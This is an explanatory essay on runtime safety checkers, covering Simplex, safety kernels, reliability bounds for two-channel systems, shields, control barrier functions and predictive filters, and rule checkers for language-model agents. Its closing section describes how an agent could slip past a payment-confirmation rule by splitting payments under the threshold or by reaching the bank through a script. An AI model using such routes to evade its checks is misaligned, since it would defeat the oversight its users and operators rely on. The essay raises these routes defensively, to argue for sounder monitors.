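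Separate hardware does not correct a wrong model of the plant. A circuit that works perfectly will still let the cart hit the wall if its braking figure is wrong. The circuit also needs its own power supply and its own access to the sensors, or one failure can disable both it and the controller it checks. Traffic engineers had similarly chosen separate hardware for the Malfunction Management Unit.

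Extra hardware adds cost, so Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, restart the computer to clear faults, aiming to use an operating system without relying on its correctness. The switching rule has to allow for the restart, because the machine keeps moving in the meantime. If a restart took 0.5 seconds and the cart's motor kept accelerating throughout, the switch would have to happen 17.8 metres from the wall instead of 8.05. Brakes that come on automatically during a restart would avoid most of that extra distance, but a machine without a safe state needs a region large enough to drift in until the restart ends.

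### Four answers to the three questions

Each design observes something different, so each has its own rule for objecting and its own response.

| Design | What can it observe? | By what rule does it object? | What does it do when it objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety kernel | commands that pass through it, and its own record of the devices | the command would break a safety predicate | refuses the command; some kernels also shut the device down |
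| Command-monitor pair | the orders of both channels, and the position of the control surface | two values differ by more than a threshold for longer than the confirmation time | disconnects the computer, and another takes over |
| Acceptance test in a recovery block | the program's result, and any inputs the test needs | the result breaks a rule | restores the saved data and runs another version |
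| Simplex | the measured state of the machine, and in some versions the proposed command | the next state could be outside the recoverable region | hands control to the verified safety controller |

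## How much reliability a simple checker adds

Each of the four designs adds a checker to a program that may fail. To judge whether a design is safe enough, a regulator needs to know how much the checker lowers the chance of an accident. For an airliner, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and testing alone cannot show that a program meets it.

### The limits of testing

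A program with a constant failure rate of λ per hour survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−λT), which is about 5 per cent when λT = 3. After T hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/T. Showing that a program meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. A failure that never occurred in the Airbus fleet's 40 million flight hours could still have a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 75 times the limit.

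Butler and Finelli at NASA examined ways to shorten the test in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten thousand computers in parallel would cut that to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten computers.

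Testers can also use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The fitted curve reached the target after 23 fixes, with each bug appearing about a quarter as often as the one before. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

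Testers can measure each version of a program separately, but the reliability of a majority vote among several versions also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails on one run in a million. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If they don't, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² an hour. Experiments cannot settle whether the versions are independent at this level. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

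Programs that rarely have to act are easier to test. Under Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that handles one input a day could pass the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, but a reactor's shutdown system may have to act only once in several years.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Sha asked in 2001 whether building several different versions really makes software more robust when the money for development is limited. The University of Illinois slides based on his work start from three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula fits the first two:

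R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, works without failure for a time t, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. With kt = 1, C = 1 and a total effort of 10, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One version with all the effort | e^(−1/10) | 0.905 |
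| Three versions with a third of the effort each, majority vote | r = e^(−3/10) = 0.741, then 3r² − 2r³ | 0.833 |
| Simple core (C = 0.1) with half the effort | e^(−0.1/5) | 0.980 |
| Complex part (C = 1) with the other half | e^(−1/5) | 0.819 |

Splitting the effort three ways makes each version so much worse that voting cannot make up for it. The simple core and the complex part are the two controllers of a Simplex system. The complex part fails more often than the single version would, but the system keeps its minimum service as long as the core works and takes over in time. The chance of losing that service therefore falls from 9.5 per cent to 2 per cent.

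### How far to trust the model

The case against voting weakens as the total effort grows. With an effort of 100 instead of 10, one version has a reliability of 0.990, three voting versions 0.997 and the simple core 0.998. Voting is more reliable than the single version once the effort exceeds about 22, and at an effort of 1,000 it is also more reliable than the simple core, at 0.99997 against 0.9998.

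Those figures for voting depend on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted. At an effort of 1,000, each version fails with a probability of 0.003. If another version shared one in ten of those failures, the vote would fail with a probability of at least 0.0003, making it less reliable than the simple core, which fails with a probability of 0.0002. The model therefore favours voting only at high reliability, where nobody can verify that the versions fail independently.

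The formula for effort is also a guess, since other formulas fit the postulates. Suppose the failure rate fell only with the square root of effort, and one version still scored 0.905. Three voting versions would then score 0.932 and the simple core 0.986. Three versions would beat one, reversing the earlier ranking, but the simple core would still score highest.

The core's advantage depends on its simplicity. With half the effort and half the complexity (C = 0.5), it scores 0.905, the same as the single version. A monitor channel as complex as the channel it checks gains nothing in this model. The decision module also needs effort. If it and the core each have a complexity of 0.1 and split the core's effort equally, the probability that both work is only 0.923. Counting them as one program of complexity 0.2 gives 0.961. Because the result depends on how engineers count the parts, the formula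 can support Sha's advice to keep the trusted part small, but it cannot provide a reliability figure for a regulator to use.

### A channel that may be perfect

The system may do better than 0.980, because it needs the core only when the complex part fails. Multiplying the two failure probabilities, 0.181 and 0.020, gives a system failure probability of 0.0036, but this again assumes that the failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a similar product that is valid without that assumption.

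Their work began with the two protection systems of the Sizewell B reactor, either of which can shut it down. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to call that much software free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, the occasions when the reactor must shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple enough that engineers might claim it had no design faults.

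Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if there is no demand on which it would fail, leaving aside broken hardware. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof takes four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
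3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect whatever the demand, so its imperfection does not change the chance that A fails on this one. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore pA × pB.

The fourth step is invalid when applied to two ordinary failure rates, because a demand on which A fails is probably hard for B too. But A's failure is no evidence about whether B contains a fault somewhere.

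Suppose manufacturers build 100 such systems by the same process, and one of them has an imperfect B. Channel A fails on one demand in 1,000. In 100,000 demands spread evenly over the 100 systems, A fails about 100 times, and about one of those failures happens in the system with the imperfect B. That is about one failure in 100,000 demands, or 10⁻³ × 10⁻².

This figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. Any particular system never fails if its B is perfect, and otherwise may fail as often as A does. The claim about B is also much stronger than it looks, because a shutdown system with a 1 per cent chance of containing any fault is very good, while one with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a demand is poor.

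### Shared mistakes

Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B as well. Suppose they think it equally likely that the project went well (pA = 0.0001, pB = 0.001) or badly (pA = 0.0019, pB = 0.019). The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of pA × pB over the two cases is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice as high.

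Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability Q that some mistake common to both channels makes the whole system fail. Once Q covers all the linked doubts, the bound becomes approximately

Q + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessors' own estimates. They consider 10⁻⁵ plausible and cautious for Q, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

With better channels, at 10⁻⁴ each, the product falls a thousandfold to 10⁻⁸, but the total only halves, because Q stays at 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly refuse to accept any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system. Littlewood and Rushby say their result could mean either that people should be sceptical of claims far below that level, or that putting every linked doubt into Q is too crude a method for systems that need such claims.

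They describe another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 per cent sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that pB is, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, however the two doubts are related. The method's weakness is the remaining 15 per cent, because if the system failed once in 1,000 demands in those cases, they alone would raise its average failure probability to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

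Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, still treat the link between assessors' beliefs as an unsolved problem. They also require only "quasi-perfection" instead of perfection, meaning a failure probability so small that it hardly differs from zero in practice.

The same difficulty arises in any safety argument that combines probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a claim that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. Monitoring incidents, revising the safety argument and taking the system offline may all depend on the same budget and team. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is about 86 per cent. Even if they are not independent, the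 chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three 5 per cent chances of failure, so the chance that all three succeed is at least 85 per cent.

### Evidence for "probably perfect"

Assessors can rely on tests for channel A. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to claim a failure probability as low as about 10⁻⁴ per demand, if the tests match real use and the testers can reliably tell a right response from a wrong one. By the 3/T rule, a claim of 10⁻⁴ requires 30,000 demands without a failure.

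The main evidence for channel B is a precise specification of the critical safety properties, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without a failure. Assessors should ask how much of the channel the proof covers (the design, the code that actually runs, the sensors) and how far they trust the proof tools. Even with a valid proof, the channel may be imperfect because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ is credible for well-analysed software. If the final tests or proofs find even one fault, the claim no longer holds and the developers must replace the channel.

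To illustrate what tests can contribute, suppose assessors begin 90 per cent sure that B is perfect, and believe that if it isn't, it fails on one demand in 1,000. After 5,000 demands without a failure, the probability that B is imperfect drops from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million demands, the same tests leave the probability at almost 10 per cent, so assessors need proof to deal with such rare faults.

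Developers have long used the most demanding aviation guidelines for software that must not fail more than 10⁻⁹ times an hour, and that software has a good record. Littlewood and Rushby also argue that this record makes more sense if much of the software has no faults than if all of it has faults that almost never show. But the flawed sensor rule behind Qantas flight 72 came out of a careful aviation process too. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they "really have little idea" what values would emerge in practice.

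Some researchers are cautious about any such number, including Littlewood himself, who had argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are relatively modest. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He also warned that those who only follow a standard, and never estimate a figure, may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, since no experiment can confirm a model's prediction at 10⁻⁹. The theorem needs no such experiment, but the values that assessors put into it need evidence.

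### When the checker acts without need

A checker can also shut down a system that was working. If a reactor needs to shut down once in ten years, a protection system that fails on 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands misses a shutdown only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. The rarity of demands doesn't reduce the rate of needless shutdowns, because they can happen at any moment. Since either channel can shut the reactor down, B adds its own needless shutdowns to A's.

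Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to monitored systems, in which A works continuously and B only raises an alarm that makes other equipment disregard A. Aviation guidelines recommend this design. They allow a system that needs the highest level of assurance, level A, to combine a main channel developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A. The bound on its risk is

risk per hour ≤ c₁ (M₁ + f × p₁) + c₂ (M₂ + g × p₂)

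- c₁ is the cost of a dangerous failure that the monitor misses, and c₂ the cost of a needless alarm.
- f is the rate at which the main channel fails dangerously.
- p₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure.
- p₂ is the probability that it has a fault that could make it raise a needless alarm, and g is the rate of such alarms if it does.
- M₁ and M₂ are the rates of both kinds of failure caused by parts that the channels share, such as sensors.

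If f = 10⁻⁵ per hour, g = 10⁻³ per hour, p₁ = p₂ = 10⁻³, and M₁ = M₂ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, a monitor reduces missed failures from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour but adds about 10⁻⁶ needless alarms per hour. If a needless alarm does a hundredth as much harm as a missed failure, the monitor makes the total risk about 480 times lower. If it does equal harm, the total risk is only about ten times lower, and nearly all of what remains comes from the monitor's needless alarms.

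The formula leaves out the correct alarms. With these numbers they occur once in 100,000 hours, and each time another system must replace A, a problem Littlewood and Rushby leave to future work. On flight CI202 at Taipei, the second and third computers shut down for the same reason as the first, so the rate for a single monitor would have been a poor guide to the chance of losing all three.

Trying to prevent false alarms can disable a checker. On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably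 wanted to prevent false alarms. They would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. A false alarm would only have sent the crew through a troubleshooting procedure.

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any reading above that rate as a sign that a data bus had failed. It reset the bus, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

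That monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so a proof of its code would not have helped. An implausible reading is only a rough sign of a broken bus, and its accuracy varies with the situation. That accuracy is a matter of reliability, which the probability of perfection does not cover. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor, and suggest that the designers should have considered a fault-tolerant bus or added check digits to the data instead.

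## Safety filters for learned controllers and what they inherited

Engineers could read the rule that blanked the A300's displays and see why it had failed, but a learned controller has no such rule for them to read. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself to earn more. The result is often a neural network, a long list of numbers whose effect on the machine nobody can work out by inspection. The program also tries bad actions while it learns, so the machine needs protection from the start of training.

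Safety filters protect machines that run learned controllers. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a perfect filter as "least-restrictive", meaning that it changes an action only if the action would take the machine out of the largest possible recoverable region. That region is the set of all states from which some controller could still keep the machine safe.

### The cart at 7.8 metres

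The cart is again moving toward the wall at 8 metres per second, with at most 5 metres per second squared of acceleration or braking and a new command every 0.1 seconds. At 7.8 metres, a Simplex system that looks only at the cart's state has already handed over, because its limit is 8.05 metres. A filter instead works out the largest acceleration u after which the cart could still stop in time:

7.8 − 0.8 − 0.005u ≥ (8 + 0.1u)² / 10

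The left side is the distance to the wall after one more period, and the right side is the distance the cart would then need to stop. Multiplying out gives

0.001u² + 0.165u − 0.6 ≤ 0

u ≤ (−0.165 + √(0.165² + 0.0024)) / 0.002 = 3.56

Any command up to 3.56 metres per second squared therefore reaches the motor unchanged, and the filter reduces any larger command to 3.56. The table shows what the motor receives under each design.

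| Controller's request at 7.8 m | Simplex, state only | Simplex, checking the command | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate at 5 | brake at 5 | brake at 5 | accelerate at 3.56 |
| accelerate at 3 | brake at 5 | accelerate at 3 | accelerate at 3 |
| hold speed | brake at 5 | hold speed | hold speed |

The filter interferes least, but it leaves no safety margin. If it sends 3.56, the cart is 6.98 metres from the wall one period later, moving at 8.36 metres per second, and needs that whole distance to stop. Only full braking is safe from then on, and the cart stops at the wall.

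Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the same example of a car and a wall in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Run time assurance is their name for any mechanism that checks an unverified controller's commands while the machine runs. They treat Simplex as one branch of it and filters that solve for the nearest safe command as another.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a filter that a computer can build automatically from a written rule. They call it a shield. Designers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The letter G means "always", so

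G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

requires the water in a tank to stay above 0 and below 100 litres at all times. Their example is a hot-water tank whose heater uses more or less energy depending on the level, in a way nobody knows in advance. The learning program has to find an efficient way to operate the inlet valve. A further rule says that after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Designers know only that the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2.

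The computer builds the shield before learning starts:

1. It combines the rules with the rough model of the tank into a list of possible situations, such as "level 50, valve opened one second ago". The tank has 602 of them.
2. It treats control as a game. At each step the environment chooses any flow that the model allows, and the shield chooses a valve setting.
3. It removes every situation that breaks a rule, then every situation from which the environment can force a breach whatever the shield does, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
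4. In each remaining situation, it permits only the settings that are certain to lead to another remaining situation.

The finished shield enforces two limits that do not appear in the rules. It does not let the program open the valve above 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. From 93 the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. When the level is very low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

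A shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the program's choice when that choice is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the program can rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. The shield must stay in place after training, because a program whose unsafe choices were always replaced may still make them.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine video game *Seaquest* and the tank. The unshielded car was still crashing when its training ended, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest* the shield did not change the score, but it stopped the submarine from breaking the rules about when to surface. Building the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less.

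The guarantee depends on the rough model. The construction counts anything the real tank does outside that model as a win for the shield, so the shield is not required to handle it. If a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a complete list of situations is impractical for many machines. Control barrier functions replace the list with a formula. Designers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative in all others. For the cart, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the maximum braking. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition that a command u must meet:

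ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as γh for a positive constant γ. The spare distance h may shrink, but the fastest allowed rate falls as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not shrink. A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0.

If k(x) is the command that the controller proposes, the filter solves this problem in every period:

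minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as the cart's acceleration does, this is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. With α(h) = γh, the condition for the cart becomes

u ≤ b (γh/v − 1)

At 7.8 metres and 8 metres per second, h is 1.4 metres. The effect of the filter depends on γ:

| γ (per second) | Distance at which the filter first slows a cart moving at 8 m/s | Largest command at 7.8 m |
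|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 m | brake at 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.0 m | brake at 0.63 |
| 10 | 7.2 m | accelerate at 3.75 |

A small γ makes the filter intervene early and gently, and a large one lets the controller continue for longer. The last figure is too high because the formula assumes that the computer corrects the command continuously, but the cart keeps each command for 0.1 seconds. After one period at 3.75, the cart would be about 3 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. Designers have to choose γ to suit the control period or leave a margin.

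Barrier functions can also help a machine that noise has pushed slightly outside the safe set, because the condition requires h to rise when h is negative. For the cart, this works only if the real brakes are stronger than the figure b used to calculate h = d − v²/(2b). If the two are equal, full braking only keeps h constant. If the designers use 4 metres per second squared and the real brakes deliver 5, full braking at 8 metres per second makes h rise at 2 metres per second.

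*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control, in which a car should hold a chosen speed but keep its distance from the car ahead. The two goals conflict when the car ahead is slower. The program treats the distance as a strict condition and the speed as one it may relax, so the car slows down.

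### Predictive filters

Finding a good h for a complicated machine can be very hard. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid it by making the filter plan ahead in every period:

1. The filter searches for a series of N commands whose first member is as close as possible to the controller's proposal. The series must keep the machine within its limits and end in a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple controller is known to be safe.
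2. If the filter finds such a series, it sends the first command. The rest is a backup plan.
3. One period later it searches again from the new state.
4. If no series of full length exists, it searches for one that is a step shorter. This search succeeds as long as the model is right, because the rest of the previous plan is a solution.
5. If failures continue, the plan gets shorter until the machine is in the terminal set, and the simple controller takes over.

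The terminal set for the cart consists of the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. At 7.8 metres, the filter can accept an acceleration of about 3.5 for one period, followed by 17 periods of braking, so it has to plan at least 18 periods ahead. If it planned only ten periods ahead, it would never let the cart exceed 4.5 metres per second, because nine periods of braking can't remove more speed than that. The learned controller would then lose much of the machine's range.

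An aircraft cannot use standing still as its terminal set. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe place for fixed-wing aircraft and staying in a safe orbit for spacecraft. Both let a machine without a safe state wait indefinitely, or until its fuel runs out, as long as its controls keep working.

The filter can use a model learned from data. It then tightens the limits on each later step of the plan to allow for prediction errors, and avoids states in which the model is too uncertain. The filter then guarantees only a probability that the machine never breaks its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated this in a simulation of a pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The learning program started with data only from around the downward position. After eight attempts totalling 30 seconds, it raised the pendulum without having broken a limit. The filter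 intervened less often as the model improved. Without a filter, the same learning program broke the limits.

### Filters around human pilots

Airbus flight computers modified unsafe commands long before anyone filtered a learned controller. In normal operation, the control laws of Airbus fly-by-wire airliners include flight envelope protection, which limits quantities such as load factor and angle of attack. With the flaps retracted, a pilot who pulls the side-stick fully back gets at most 2.5 g. The computers pass ordinary commands unchanged and reduce extreme ones, as the filter does for the cart.

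Airbus put its protection inside the main flight control computers, as part of their most sophisticated control laws, so its safety argument covers the whole computer. A Simplex decision module or a shield is instead separate from the complex program. The Airbus protection pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72. A safety kernel that wrongly refuses a command adds no movement of its own, but a component that can change commands can itself create a hazard.

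A later American system is closer to Simplex, with the pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. It takes control when that path would come within a set margin of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

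Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In 1995, researchers studied how late the system could act by having pilots dive toward the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance. Another requirement forbids the system to act when equipment it depends on has failed. Such a rule would have helped on the Qantas flight only if the computers had recognised the failure, but the faulty unit was marking its data as valid.

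### Where filters fail

Sometimes no command satisfies both a filter's safety condition and the limits of the actuators. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find out in advance where this happens for some linear systems. It can happen to the cart if its designers adopt the plausible rule "stay at least one second's travel from the wall" and write h = d − v × (1 second). At 8 metres and 8 metres per second, h is zero and the condition requires braking at 8 metres per second squared. The brakes deliver only 5, so no permitted command satisfies the condition, although the cart could still stop before the wall. Calculating the spare distance from the actual brakes avoids the conflict.

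Other failures leave the machine safe but unable to do its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines filtered machines that come to rest in the wrong place, circle endlessly or drift away without limit. Suppose a robot drives straight at its goal and a round pillar stands directly in the way. Close to the pillar, standing still is the safe command nearest to the one proposed, so the robot stops there until something pushes it off the line.

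Researchers disagree about whether Simplex or barrier-function filters jerk the machine more. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid switching, or chatter, with Simplex. If the cart's controller always commands full acceleration, a Simplex system that checks each command will, starting from 7.8 metres, brake fully for three periods, allow full acceleration for one and then brake again. The remedy is to keep the safety controller in charge until a separate release condition holds. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes both chatter and a heavier computing load to barrier-function filters, and recommends Simplex for small, time-critical computers. Both can be right because, although a barrier function gives smooth commands in theory, a filter with a high γ and a slow computer overshoots and then overcorrects.

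To reduce the computing load, engineers may replace the exact calculation with a neural network trained to imitate it. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer such an approximation for systems with tight time limits, but state that the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. An error of 0.1 metres per second squared at 7.8 metres would let the cart accelerate at 3.66, after which it could no longer stop in time. Safe sets that a network has learned from data have the same weakness. Engineers need to either verify the network or check its output with something simpler.

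Errors in the model of the machine are a more general problem. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small errors can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that is allowed to exceed the limits slightly, so it always has a solution. That solution steers the machine back to where the original filter works.

The cart shows why such errors do more harm when the filter is less restrictive. On the wet floor, where the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, a cart that starts braking 7.8 metres from the wall hits it at about 1.3 metres per second. If the filter first lets the cart accelerate at 3.56 metres per second squared for one period, it hits at about 3.7 metres per second. The extra caution that looks wasteful on a dry floor also protects against some errors that nobody anticipated.

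Perception is the least settled part of safety filtering. Hsu and colleagues note that most research on safe control assumes that the filter knows the machine's state perfectly. A learned controller often works from camera images, and if a second network turns those images into distances for the filter, the filter depends on a program as hard to verify as the one it guards. If that network is wrong by more than half a metre on one image in 10,000, then at ten images a second it makes such an error about every 17 minutes. A fixed margin works only if the maximum error is known. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) therefore aims for statistical assurances for robots that navigate by learned perception, which limit how often failures occur but do not rule them out.

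Results with people are more encouraging. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) studied assisted driving in motor racing. Their filter made driving significantly safer than driving without help. It also intervened more smoothly than a least-restrictive filter and left drivers with more control. A least-restrictive filter changes the fewest commands because it waits until the last possible moment, but its interventions are abrupt, and that may matter more to a driver than how many there are.

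### Inherited traits and mere likenesses

The three kinds of filter share many traits with the older designs, but authors document only some of the links. The table compares them.

| Trait | Earlier designs that had it | Today's filters | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action passes a check | reference monitor, safety kernel, safety bag | all three kinds | likeness |
| The controller may do anything | security kernel, Simplex | all three kinds, within actuator limits | documented for run time assurance, likeness for shields |
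| A fallback is ready | recovery block, Simplex | backup plan in predictive filters; in the others, a guarantee that some safe action exists | documented for run time assurance; predictive filters cite other work |
| Small verified core | safety kernel, Simplex | possible for simple shields, hard for planners | likeness, partly lost |
| Separate hardware | traffic lights' external unit, System-Level Simplex | not part of the basic designs | mostly lost |
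| Independent sensors | some Airbus checks | the filter usually reads the same state as the controller | mostly lost |

Simplex's influence is best documented in run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe Simplex by name and cite Sha's work. They report that the first standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, built on the Simplex architecture, and that its second version allowed other filters. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the Simplex switching rule as a formula and lists it as one type of filter. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives unverified algorithms, such as those of machine learning, as a reason techniques like Simplex were becoming more important.

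The other lines of work have different origins. Ames and colleagues trace barrier functions to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which gives the conditions under which a moving system can never leave a set, and to methods from the 2000s for verifying systems that mix continuous motion with switching. Their history doesn't mention Simplex. Alshiekh and colleagues credit the idea of a shield to a 2015 paper by Bloem and three others, and cite no work on Simplex or safety kernels. Wabersich and Zeilinger cite a safety framework that Gillula and Tomlin published in 2011, in which a safe set and a matching control policy can override a learning program, nearly the same arrangement as in Simplex.

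A missing citation does not prove that an idea arose independently, since authors may have absorbed it from colleagues or textbooks. But Hsu and colleagues report "occasional reinvention of existing ideas" among the communities that work on safe control. Shared vocabulary is not reliable evidence of influence either. Control theorists call the largest achievable safe set of states the "viability kernel", which is unrelated to Rushby's small program.

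The loss of the small core matters most for the safety argument. The tank's shield is a table of a few hundred entries, which engineers could check completely. The pendulum's predictive filter used a general-purpose numerical solver in each period to solve a nonlinear planning problem over 20 steps. Such a solver takes a lot of work to verify and may not find an answer in time.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way round this that also works when the backup controller is a neural network. The untrusted part only proposes a recovery path. A monitor simulates the path and accepts it if it stays within the limits and ends in a known safe set. If the next proposal fails, the machine follows the last path that passed. This is an acceptance test, and it suits this setting because simulating a given path is much easier than finding a good one. The trusted component shrinks to the simulation, the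 safe set, the stored path and the switch, though the simulation's model of the machine still has to be right.

The mathematics doesn't cover separate hardware or independent sensors, so engineers have to add them when they build a product. The *Seaquest* experiment shows how much a separate source of information helps. The learning program saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would need its own depth gauge and oxygen sensor, and these can fail.

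### Rule checkers for software agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to call, for example to run code or make a payment. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules that a checker enforces while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. For example, a rule might apply to financial transactions (the trigger) above a threshold amount (the predicate) and require the user's confirmation (the enforcement). The developers built versions for agents that execute code, for robots and for self-driving cars.

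The payment rule works like a safety kernel's dose limit. It checks a call against a condition and can hold the call back. It has no equation that predicts the next state of the world, no recoverable region and no verified controller that could do the agent's work. It can therefore prevent faults of commission on the calls it checks, but it can't make the agent finish its task.

Rushby's condition that the predicate must hold after every sequence of operations also shows how to attack such rules. If the rule asks for confirmation above $500, an agent can make five payments of $400 and spend $2,000 without triggering it. The checker needs its own running total, which the agent must not be able to change, just as the surgical device's kernel needs one for the X-ray dose. The rule also fails if the agent can reach the money another way. An agent allowed to run any program could contact the bank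 from a script, and the checker would receive only a call to run code.

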